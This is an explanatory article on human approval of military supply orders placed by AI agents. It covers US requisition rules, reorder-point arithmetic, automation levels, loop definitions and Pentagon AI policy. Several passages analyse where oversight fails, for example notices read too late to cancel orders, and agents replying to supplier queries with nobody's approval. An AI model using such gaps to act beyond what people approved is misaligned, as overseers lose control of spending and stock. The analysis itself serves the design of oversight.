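# Human approval of military supply and procurement orders placed by AI agents

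## How does software come to order military supplies?

Armed forces use fuel, food, spare parts and ammunition every day, and they run software that tracks what is left and orders more. Some of that software can place an order without anyone approving it first. Other programs stop at an approval gate, where a person must approve the order before it can go ahead.

Approval gates are much older than AI, but AI agents have reopened the question of where those gates belong. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act in other systems, for example by submitting an order. As well as doing the arithmetic, such an agent could pick the item, set the quantity, write the reason for the order and answer the supplier's queries. Whether a person should still have to approve the order depends a good deal on what it leads to. The United States has the fullest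 public record of its supply rules, so an order is easiest to trace there.

### From the gauge to the delivery

Suppose a battalion draws engine oil from a metered tank, and the tank is getting low.

A person or a sensor has to measure the oil, and in much of the US Army people still do this kind of work by hand. *Automating Reporting for Better AI* (Paddock and Kilbride, 2026) describes soldiers who gauge the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick. Paddock and Kilbride, both officers at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, want cheap sensors to take over, and they imagine a truck whose fault codes lead to a replacement part with little human handling. But in a test they report, getting a handful of fault codes out of four tanks took a special software upgrade and days of hands-on work with each vehicle.

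They argue for sensors because people misreport, through haste or to avoid scrutiny, and an algorithm working from such reports gives advice that looks precise but is wrong. That is fair, but a broken sensor does the same damage. Although nobody formally approves a meter reading, a clerk who types one in may notice that it is absurd, and replacing the clerk with a sensor removes that check.

Next, software turns past readings into a forecast. DoD (2018), the US Department of Defense's manual on demand and supply planning, recommends at least two years of demand history, and preferably five, for judging whether an item's demand is steady enough to forecast. It lists models ranging from a simple moving average to neural networks. Managers must filter out atypical data and flag any forecast outside set limits for review. A person may step in here for the first time, to look at a forecast before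 any order exists.

A new order is triggered when stock falls to a set level called the reorder point. Under the DoD manual, the stock figure used for this comparison is the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock due in, minus stock due out. In GCSS-Army, the Army's main supply system, a planning module calculates which parts a unit should hold, how many, and the reorder point for each, as the U.S. Army's *Distribution Requirements Planning* explains. Under DoD's procedure for unit-level stock, a "materiel manager" then raises the order. Software can also raise it, and a single setting may determine whether a person must approve it. Datastream's *generating requisitions and purchase orders from low stock*, a help page for a commercial stock program, explains that an administrator can have every automatic requisition for a store begin with the status "Approved". Otherwise, a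 person must approve the requisitions the program generates.

A battalion normally sends a requisition, a request for stock that the military already owns or manages. It travels as a coded message with a number that identifies the sender and a priority from 01 to 15. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which buys and manages most of the US forces' consumable supplies and spare parts, sets the rules for requisitions. DLA's *Requisitioning* (2025) ties human review to urgency. Commanders must personally review requests with urgency code A, where the unit cannot do its mission without the item. For code B, where the lack only impairs the mission, they must name reviewers in writing. The review requirement does not cover code C, which is for routine replenishment, so it does not apply to most of the orders that a reorder rule will produce. However, urgent replenishment of forward stocks overseas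 counts as code B when mission-essential items have fallen below their safety level.

Some systems add their own checks. In DPAS, a Pentagon property and warehouse system, a replenishment request goes through warehouse approval "as needed" and then a second review. A denial at the second review closes the request, and the warehouse is notified.

Williams (2014), in *Army Sustainment Command's role in replacing the Standard Army Retail Supply System*, described how GCSS-Army handled orders and funds when the Army was still introducing it. A supply request went to a holding area called ZPARK, similar to an online shopping cart, where a user validated the request and the funds. A set of release rules then picked out costly orders, excessive quantities, sensitive items, and specific goods such as compasses and laptops for a manager to check. The manager checked these orders only after the system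 had obligated the funds, meaning that it had legally committed government money, so stopping a bad order meant reversing a commitment already made.

Army commanders also have to approve repair parts that cost more than $500, a rule that Paddock and Kilbride consider bureaucratic drag. The U.S. Army's *Using GCSS-Army to Address the Challenge of Long Lead Time Parts* describes a unit that typically allowed up to two weeks for a part order to clear ZPARK and the release rules and be processed.

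The supplier compares the requisition with its stock records and may query a quantity that looks excessive. A US unit normally has 30 days to reply to a query, and the reply can lower the quantity but cannot raise it. If nobody replies, the supplier's system cancels the requisition. Once any query is resolved, the supplier issues a release order that directs a depot to ship the oil if it is in stock.

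If stock is short, the government may have to buy more. A procurement order commits it to pay a supplier, and DoD's manual allows time beforehand for staff to review and approve the purchase request, check the technical data and award the contract. A contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, signs on its behalf. Someone must then separately decide to commit trucks and crews to move the oil.

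### Three acts called resupply

"Resupply" can mean the requisition, the procurement order or the journey, and a mistake costs something different in each.

A requisition moves goods within the government. The General Services Administration, which supplies other federal agencies, describes its own version in *Requisition programs* as "a simple government-to-government transfer". If the battalion requisitions oil it does not need, the government still owns the oil, but the loss falls on any unit that needed it and went without. DLA's rules guard against this by reserving scarce items for the three highest priority codes and by checking the codes reserved for top national programmes, with automatic downgrading in some cases. For the unit that gives up its parts, the U.S. Army article on stock planning proposes a minimum stock that other units cannot take and notifications that let the commander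 approve a transfer.

A procurement order puts public money at risk, often in larger amounts, because wholesale buyers order for many units at once. DoD's manual normally limits an order to 24 months of forecast demand, so a forecast of twice the actual demand would permit a purchase that takes four years to use up.

Requisitioning and purchasing are linked. Requisitions from units make up much of the demand history that wholesale buyers use to forecast, and a valid requisition for an item that nobody stocks is enough to start a purchase. If human approval is required only before a contract is signed, it comes after any false demand has entered the records.

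The third act is the resupply mission, the physical movement of supplies to a unit, in which people can be killed. Solis (2026), in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage*, argues that a unit takes on risk from the moment it requests supplies, because the request exposes its communications and intentions, and that the convoys are targets. He proposes that software predict the need and send the supplies before anyone asks. DoD's manual already provides for a more limited version, in which the wholesale level pushes stock to units on a planned schedule. Solis writes as if looking back from 2035, so his essay offers an argument but no evidence about systems in use. He also does not address the risk that a false prediction would send a crew down a dangerous road unnecessarily. Approving a requisition at a desk does not involve assessing that danger, and the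 approver may not know which road the crew will take.

### How much the software gets to decide

Four kinds of software can have a hand in an order. They differ in how much people have settled before the software runs.

| Software | What it may decide | What people have already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reorder rule | Whether stock has reached the set level, and so whether to order | The item, the level and the quantity |
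| Forecasting model | How much demand to expect, and through that the reorder level | The type of model, the data and the limits for odd results |
| Scripted office automation | Which of its written branches applies, as it copies figures and fills in forms | Every step and every branch |
| AI agent | Which steps to take and in what order, including item, quantity, source and stated reason where its permissions allow | The goal, the systems it can reach and its permissions |

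An ordinary order may involve several pieces of software. A forecasting model estimates demand, a reorder rule compares stock with a level based on that estimate, and a script fills in the requisition. Each can be badly wrong, but only within a narrow range. A rule for engine oil, for example, will never order tyres. An AI agent with a general instruction to keep the trucks running might order them, and that might be the right decision.

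The actions that the software's account can complete by itself are what matter for approval. A thirty-year-old reorder rule with permission to submit requisitions has more power over stock than an agent that can only draft them. Some of DoD's forecasting models are neural networks, but machine learning alone does not make them agents. A model that produces a demand figure does not determine who sends the order or what happens when the supplier objects.

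### The reorder point, and a meter that reads double

The textbook formula for a reorder point is

R = dL + zσ√L

R is the reorder point in units of stock, d is the average daily demand, and L is the lead time, the number of days between placing an order and receiving the goods. The standard deviation of daily demand, σ, measures how much demand varies from day to day. The planner chooses z according to how cautious they want to be. A z of 1.65 gives roughly a 95 per cent chance of not running out during the lead time, provided that daily demand follows a bell curve and one day's demand does not affect the next.

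dL is what the battalion expects to use while it waits, and zσ√L is the safety stock. The safety stock grows with √L because days of high and low use partly cancel out. Over L days the variances add up to Lσ², so the standard deviation is σ√L. DoD's manual has the same structure for a unit's consumable items, with expected use during the order and shipping time plus a safety level, but it derives the safety level from a cost calculation and adds any special reserves.

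Suppose the battalion uses 20 units of oil a day, with a lead time of 9 days, σ of 6 and z of 1.65. Expected use over the lead time is 20 × 9 = 180 units. Safety stock is 1.65 × 6 × √9, or about 30. The reorder point is the sum of the two, about 210. The battalion holds 300 units and has nothing on order, so it does not need to order for about four more days.

If a faulty meter reports 40 units a day and nothing else changes, expected use becomes 360 and the reorder point about 390. The battalion has only 300 units, so the software places an order. Under DoD's method for military units, the order raises stock to the reorder point plus an operating level, the amount meant to last between deliveries. With an operating level of 200, the battalion requests about 290 units that it has no present use for, even though the software's arithmetic is correct throughout.

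Better forecasting would help somewhat. If d were a 30-day moving average, a single day's false reading would raise the reorder point only to about 216, and with 300 units in stock, the average would have to rise just above 30 a day to trigger an order. But a moving average is just as slow to register a real doubling, such as a sudden offensive might cause, and the meter alone doesn't show whether a doubling is real. If it is, 300 units last seven and a half days against a lead time of nine, so the battalion will run out even if the order is sent immediately.

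Time spent waiting for approval is part of L, so an approval gate raises the reorder point. If a busy approver adds three days, the correct reorder point rises from about 210 units to about 274. Most of that increase is the 60 units the battalion will use during the extra wait, so the order has to start about three days sooner. The lasting addition to stock is small, because the safety stock grows only from about 30 to about 34. An unplanned delay is worse. If the reorder point stays at 210 and approval takes three days, the battalion can expect to need 240 units before the oil arrives, and it will probably run out.

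The existing checks might well miss the false order. DLA's review by urgency does not cover it because it is routine replenishment, and oil is neither a sensitive item nor very expensive. The supplier may query the quantity but does not have to, and if it does, an AI agent that handles the battalion's correspondence could answer by citing the same faulty meter. If a person had to approve the order before it was sent, they might walk over to the tank and look, or they might approve it in two seconds along with forty others.

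## How does military policy define human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop?

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A system is human-in-the-loop if it cannot carry out an action until a person approves it. It is human-on-the-loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. Military planners would call a person who approves an AI agent's supply order a "human in the loop", whether or not that person checked in person that the supplies were needed.

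Those are the common meanings, but not everyone uses them. Engineers developed the underlying ideas for remotely controlled machines, and campaigners later used the loop terms to classify weapons. The terms do not appear in the policy statement or glossary of the main US directive on autonomous weapons.

An order for spare parts shows how the two definitions differ. Suppose an AI agent at an army workshop reads fault codes from the unit's trucks, predicts that the unit will soon run short of alternators, and prepares a requisition for twelve. A supply sergeant is responsible for the account the agent uses.

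### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share control of underwater machines. It included a ten-level scale, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and the table below follows their version.

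| Level | Who does what | The alternator order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The sergeant works out the need and types the requisition |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options | The agent lists every part and quantity the unit could order |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few | The agent offers eight, twelve or twenty alternators |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option | The agent recommends twelve and the sergeant types the requisition |
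| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The sergeant clicks "approve" and the agent submits |
| 6 | The person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts | The agent submits in four hours unless the sergeant objects |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | The agent submits and sends the sergeant a notice |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked | The sergeant finds out by looking the order up |
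| 9 | The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person | The agent reports only the orders it classes as unusual |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, ignoring the person | The agent orders and tells nobody |

At level 5, a person must approve an action before it happens. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7, the person is told afterward. Levels 1 to 4 are also human-in-the-loop because the person both consents to the action and carries it out.

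Levels 5 and 6 may look almost the same on a screen. If the sergeant is away, a level 5 order waits for them to return, while a level 6 order goes out without them. The supplier queries described earlier have the opposite default to level 6, since failing to reply cancels the requisition.

A timed veto limits delay. Waiting three days for approval raised the correct reorder point for the battalion's oil from about 210 units to about 274, while a four-hour veto window would raise it only to about 213. However, if the sergeant is absent or overloaded, every order goes through by default.

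Level 7 is human-on-the-loop only if the person sees the notice while the action can still be undone. Suppose an order is easy to cancel until the depot releases the alternators, six hours after it receives the requisition, and impractical to cancel afterwards. If the agent submits orders at random times and the sergeant reads the notices once every 24 hours, the sergeant will see about a quarter of the orders in time (6 ÷ 24). For the other three quarters, the sergeant is out of the loop in practice, despite receiving a notice for every order. Reading the notices every six hours would fix this, but someone would have to read them overnight.

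The 2000 paper also divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level of automation. In the alternator case, the agent might collect fault codes and forecast failures unsupervised, then stop at level 5 for the sergeant's approval before submitting the order. The sergeant is in the loop for the submission but relies on readings and a forecast that nobody has checked, which the label "human-in-the-loop" hides when it is applied to the whole system.

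A scale built around single decisions does not handle AI agents well. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's behaviour as a trajectory of tool use, memory and delegation, whereas older test methods look at separate outputs. Suppose a sergeant approves an order for twelve alternators, the supplier queries the quantity, and the agent replies that eight will do. Nobody approved that reply, so a rule that an agent may not act without approval has to define whether the reply is a new action. Richard and colleagues also warn that delegation between agents leaves an operator less time to intervene, so having an operator present does not establish that anyone is overseeing the system.

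### Weapons in, on and out of the loop

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both while an operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without human input.

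The organisation also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. The same test makes sense for supply orders, because the sergeant who sees only a quarter of them in time has little power to supervise them.

The comparison between weapons and supply orders has limits. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) treat logistics separately from weapon systems and argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always hold for another. One difference is that a missile strike cannot be reversed, while a unit can often cancel a requisition and can return the parts even after delivery. A supervisor with the power to cancel can therefore have more control over supplies than over weapons, but that control weakens once a procurement order has created an obligation. In GCSS-Army, the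 user who validated a request was in the loop, while the manager who checked it after the system had obligated the funds was on the loop and would have had to undo that commitment to cancel the order.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It categorizes weapon systems by who selects the target.

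A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find and track possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones and time the shot. The operator's choice has to be fairly precise. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In one subcategory, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

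Semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to human-in-the-loop, operator-supervised weapons to human-on-the-loop, and other autonomous weapons to human-out-of-the-loop. The match is inexact because some homing missiles lock on only after launch, without anyone approving the lock, and can still count as semi-autonomous. The directive classes them that way if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

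If the Army applied these categories to supplies, approving an order for twelve alternators would be like selecting a specific target. Telling an agent to buy "whatever electrical parts the trucks need" would be like naming a model of tank, and the agent would count as autonomous even though a person gave the instruction.

The directive's central standard is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity from 2012, and the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, also criticizes the lack of a definition. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a think tank, points out in its annotated copy of the directive that the phrase has been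 central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, so changing it would have been very significant.

The US government defended the vagueness of the phrase in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is a fair reason not to write one rule for both a missile-defence gun and a long-range drone. But the vague wording gives critics little to check a particular weapon against, and operators can't learn from it whether to approve each shot.

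The directive does not require a human in the loop. Its standard covers what a weapon's design must allow people to do, and people may exercise their judgment when they decide to activate the weapon, before it has found a target. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the 2023 text, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. He called the changes from 2012 minor and attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

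For many autonomous weapons, the directive requires senior officials to approve the weapon itself, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

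This review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by engaging equipment, or to weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

A senior official can thus approve a type of weapon without anyone approving each use of it. An army could treat ordering software the same way, testing the agent and approving its design once, then letting it order alternators for a year. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, to stop or get more input from the operator. A similar rule for the workshop might set limits such as a list of parts, a quantity and a monthly budget. The agent would order freely within those limits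 and refer anything else to the sergeant, who would be in the loop only for exceptions.

### Does the directive cover supply software?

The directive covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems", including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and the force that such systems apply. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. It also excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems".

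That wording excludes software that orders alternators. The final exclusion is new in the 2023 text and does not appear in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), even as amended in 2017. The addition probably changed little for supply software, because the older version also dealt with weapon systems.

However, the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines it broadly as a weapon together with the related equipment, materials, services and personnel that make it self-sufficient. A determined lawyer could argue that a howitzer is not self-sufficient without shells, so the software that orders them is part of the weapon system.

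The directive's categories and standard would not fit ordering software even if it belonged to a weapon system in the dictionary's sense. The categories depend on selecting and engaging targets, and the standard concerns judgment over the use of force. An agent that orders shells may affect whether a battery can fire next week, but it does not choose or engage the targets or decide whether to use force.

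The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a driverless truck delivering the shells, even if the truck chooses its own route. Carrying ammunition does not obviously make a truck armed, whether or not it has a crew. The directive would apply if the army mounted a gun on the truck that could select and engage attackers.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Pentagon treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor feeds, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike. This would extend the directive from drones and missiles to the programs that direct them. The alternator agent would still be outside the directive because it picks parts, not targets. A harder case would be one agent that recommends strikes and also orders the missiles to replace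 those fired. Its targeting work would fall under the enlarged definition, but the directive's standard would still give no useful guidance on how many missiles it may order.

The directive does not cover supply orders, so anyone who wants to require or remove human approval of them has to rely on other rules, including the Pentagon's general principles for AI and the law on who may spend public money.

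### The revision due in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No news of a reissued directive had appeared by late 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

After this update, the White House wants a review every year to keep up with what AI systems can do and to ensure that the systems the forces adopt respect the chain of command. Neither aim requires a human in the loop. For example, an agent that orders within limits set by the workshop's commander could still respect the chain of command.

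Any revision will probably prompt disputes over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Most of that dispute doesn't matter for supply orders. A new version would apply to the alternator agent only if it removed the exclusion for non-weapon systems and also set a standard for something other than the use of force.

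### British, NATO and Chinese wording

An article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, identifies three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment."

The British Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can be involved by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. Like the American standard, this one is for weapons, so it does not cover orders for parts such as alternators. If the British Army applied it to them anyway, a sergeant who set a monthly limit on parts might satisfy it without seeing any of the orders.

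NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains principles for military AI in general, so they can apply to a supply agent used by an ally. They call for clear human responsibility and for people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A workshop using such an agent would need a named person who answers for it and a way to switch it off, but not a signature on each requisition. Switching the agent off is also weaker than a veto, because it stops future orders but not those already sent.

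China's definition is much narrower. In a 2018 position paper for the UN talks, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, carry out the whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be terminated once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Its 2022 paper separated unacceptable autonomous weapons, which have these features, from acceptable ones, which stay under human control and which people can suspend at any time. A weapon with a working stop button could therefore be highly autonomous and still acceptable. An ordering agent is not lethal, so it falls outside this definition, and a power to suspend it would in any case make it acceptable.

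None of these texts would require the sergeant to approve the order for the twelve alternators, because the British and Chinese texts deal with weapons and the NATO principles let whoever designs the system choose between prior approval and supervision.

### How the same order gets different labels

A 2026 Pentagon document uses the loop terms differently again. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The revision describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

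The alternator agent starts the process itself when it detects the fault codes, and the sergeant then approves or refuses. The sergeant is in the loop by the usual definition but not by the doctrine's wording, because they did not initiate the action, even though they do more than monitor it.

A literal reader of the doctrine could call an arrangement "human in the loop" because a human initiated the work, even if nobody approved the orders that followed. For example, a sergeant might tell an agent on Monday to keep the trucks running, and the agent might send fifty requisitions by Friday without asking again.

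When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment at the centre of "every targeting decision" as it builds a network of AI agents for commanders. Neither promise clearly covers supplies. An order for alternators is not a targeting decision, though it may be a critical operational one if enough trucks are waiting for parts.

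Business usage has moved in the other direction. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026), by two American academics, describes AI agents that watch a company's sales and stock, revise forecasts and compare remedies. In its example, a consumer goods maker's orders in its eastern region are running more than 5 per cent above plan. The agents project that the eastern distribution centre will run out of stock within 14 days, and that service will fall from 96 per cent to just over 80 per cent. They recommend moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. The planners decide whether to approve the transfer, and they carry it out themselves.

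That is level 4 on the ten-level scale, which gives humans more control than an "approve" button does. The article nonetheless calls the design "human-on-the-loop", and elsewhere describes it as a framework "with humans in the loop".

The article's label reflects a comparison with older planning software, where people ran the models every week, month or quarter and looked for problems in the output. The newer agents run continuously and call a planner only when a target is at risk. Planners now supervise the gathering and analysis of information instead of doing it themselves, but authority over the transfer has not changed. An officer who read only the title might think that companies had stopped approving such transfers, and might cite the article as a precedent for letting the alternator agent order by itself.

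The table applies the main definitions to three ways of handling the alternators. The directive covers none of the three, so its row gives only the closest analogy.

| Definition | The agent prepares each order and the sergeant must approve it | The agent sends each order and the sergeant can cancel it | The sergeant sets a general goal and the agent orders unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale | Level 5 | Level 7, if the agent always sends a notice | Levels 8 to 10, depending on what the agent reports |
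| Human Rights Watch's 2012 groups | In the loop | On the loop, if there is time to cancel | Out of the loop |
| Directive 3000.09, by analogy | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| 2026 targeting doctrine | Neither description fits | AI initiates and a human monitors | Arguably "human in the loop" |

A unit that wants the supply sergeant to consent to each order would do better to describe the approval step in its instructions than to use a "loop" term. The instructions could say that the agent may not submit or change a requisition until the sergeant has approved the item and the quantity, and that a request lapses if the sergeant has not answered by the end of the next working day. If the unit preferred to give the sergeant a veto, the instructions could say that the order goes out at that deadline unless the sergeant has rejected it.

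## Which military AI rules apply to supply orders?

Directive 3000.09 does not cover supply software, but several other policies cover all military AI, including agents that place supply orders. American or British staff must follow some of these policies, and others are promises between governments. Under most of them, people should be able to monitor a system and stop it, which is less strict than requiring a person to approve each order.

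### The 2020 principles and the off switch

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, adopted five ethical principles under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They cover both combat and non-combat uses, including logistics. They are department policy and bind its staff, but they are worded so generally that it would be hard to show that any single supply order had broken them.

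"Governable" is the principle closest to human control. It requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board, the panel of outside advisers that proposed the principles, had written of "human or automated" disengagement. Esper's text doesn't specify whether a person or a program must disengage the system. A program that froze the alternator agent's account after an odd order could therefore satisfy this requirement without human involvement.

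An off switch helps only if operators know when to use it. The software that over-ordered oil because of a faulty meter was working as designed, so an operator watching for misbehaviour would have seen none. To be governable in that case, the system would need an alarm for a sudden jump in recorded oil use. A person approving each order might notice the jump, but the principle does not require such approval.

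The 2020 ethical principles are probably still in force, though the evidence is thin. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that use AI to comply with them, and the Department of the Air Force's website lists a Pentagon plan for responsible AI guided by ethical principles. But in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the current secretary, told the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new strategy. He did not name or repeal the 2020 principles, so the headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) goes further than he did. Guidance normally applies until someone withdraws it, but an official who wanted to rewrite the principles could now cite Hegseth's instruction.

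### The 2024 framework and its missing successor

The Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, together with a framework for governing AI in national security. The framework banned some uses, such as taking people out of the loop in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses, it required safeguards that included testing, operator training and suitable human oversight, but it did not require a person to approve every action. The framework bound the Pentagon, but ordinary stock ordering was not on its list of banned uses or its list of high-impact uses.

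The White House has almost certainly rescinded that framework. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It did not name the framework, but the framework was released with NSM-25 and contained its detailed rules. The 2020 principles are four years older than NSM-25, so "associated guidance" should not include them.

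NSPM-11 binds the whole "national security enterprise", including the Pentagon, and covers all the AI these agencies adopt, so it applies to supply agents. It requires the AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A sergeant who reads the agent's notices in time to cancel a bad order has that ability. The definition describes a human-on-the-loop arrangement, and it doesn't require monitoring to happen before an order ships.

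The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises clear lines of accountability. The memorandum itself makes commanders accountable for "these obligations", which concern free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy. An ordering mistake, such as buying too many alternators, would not violate any of them.

Another clause has a more practical effect on supply software: agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the alternator agent starts ordering hundreds of parts overnight, the unit can't count on the vendor to shut it down. The government needs a way to shut the agent down itself, and someone at the workshop or at a higher level has to know how to do it.

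Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes policy more or less cautious. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, titled its announcement *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum together with an executive order on AI security from the same week, and sees the administration as more cautious than when it took office in 2025. Neither the old framework nor the new memorandum requires human approval of supply orders, so the disagreement matters less for them.

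The policy meant to fill the gap is the one that will matter. The White House gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, until 3 September 2026 to issue rules for AI in national security systems, with a classified annex due by the same date. No report of the new rules had surfaced by late 2026. Michael Horowitz, the former official who briefed reporters on the 2023 weapons directive, also treats NSM-25 as replaced in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. For now, then, the old rules are gone and their successor is not publicly known.

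### Is a supply system a national security system?

The missing policy might not cover the alternator agent anyway. Federal law counts a computer system as a national security system if, for example, it serves command and control, is an integral part of a weapon, or is critical to the direct fulfilment of a military mission. But the law excludes "routine administrative and business applications", including logistics, from that last category. A program that orders truck parts could well be a routine business application, while one that orders missiles as part of a command network probably isn't.

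OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in 2025, covers business systems and requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. NSPM-11 also names it as a model for the national security rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has adopted a definition that refers to this memorandum. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on areas such as civil rights, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

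An order for twelve alternators would not meet that test. An agent that decided how much blood a field hospital receives might meet it, because a shortage could kill patients. An agent ordering scarce interceptor missiles might also meet it, by affecting a strategic asset. A contract for office paper would not count, even though it legally binds the government, because the effect must be on one of the listed areas.

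Even where the definition applies, the required oversight only has to suit the use, so supervision with a working override could be enough. The requirement may also be waivable. Homeland Security's revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Under a similar Pentagon policy, whoever holds the waiver power would decide whether the sergeant keeps a role.

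### Hegseth's strategy and the rules it can sweep away

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. The memorandum binds the whole department. Hegseth did not mention logistics, but one of his seven lead projects, Enterprise Agents, is to produce a "playbook" for developing and deploying AI agents in the department's office work, which could easily include supply ordering. The strategy does not require human approval of supply orders or anything else.

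It generally favors fewer checks. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's actions match what its users intend. That reasoning may be defensible for a country that fears losing a war to a faster rival, but it is less persuasive for engine oil, because waiting an extra day usually does little harm if the unit has planned for it.

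Two of the strategy's instructions could weaken existing approval gates. The first creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The Army's rule that commanders approve repair parts above $500 and the release rules in GCSS-Army both seem eligible for a waiver, because they appear to come from the Army's own policy. An approval gate written into law would be much safer than one in a manual, because the board could not waive it.

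The second concerns suppliers. By 8 July 2026 the department's contracts for AI services were to include "any lawful use" language, and the department must choose models free from usage policies that limit lawful military applications. An AI company's terms might require a person to confirm every purchase its model makes. If a unit may lawfully submit a requisition without that confirmation, the company's term would probably be a limit the department now refuses, so any approval requirement has to come from the government.

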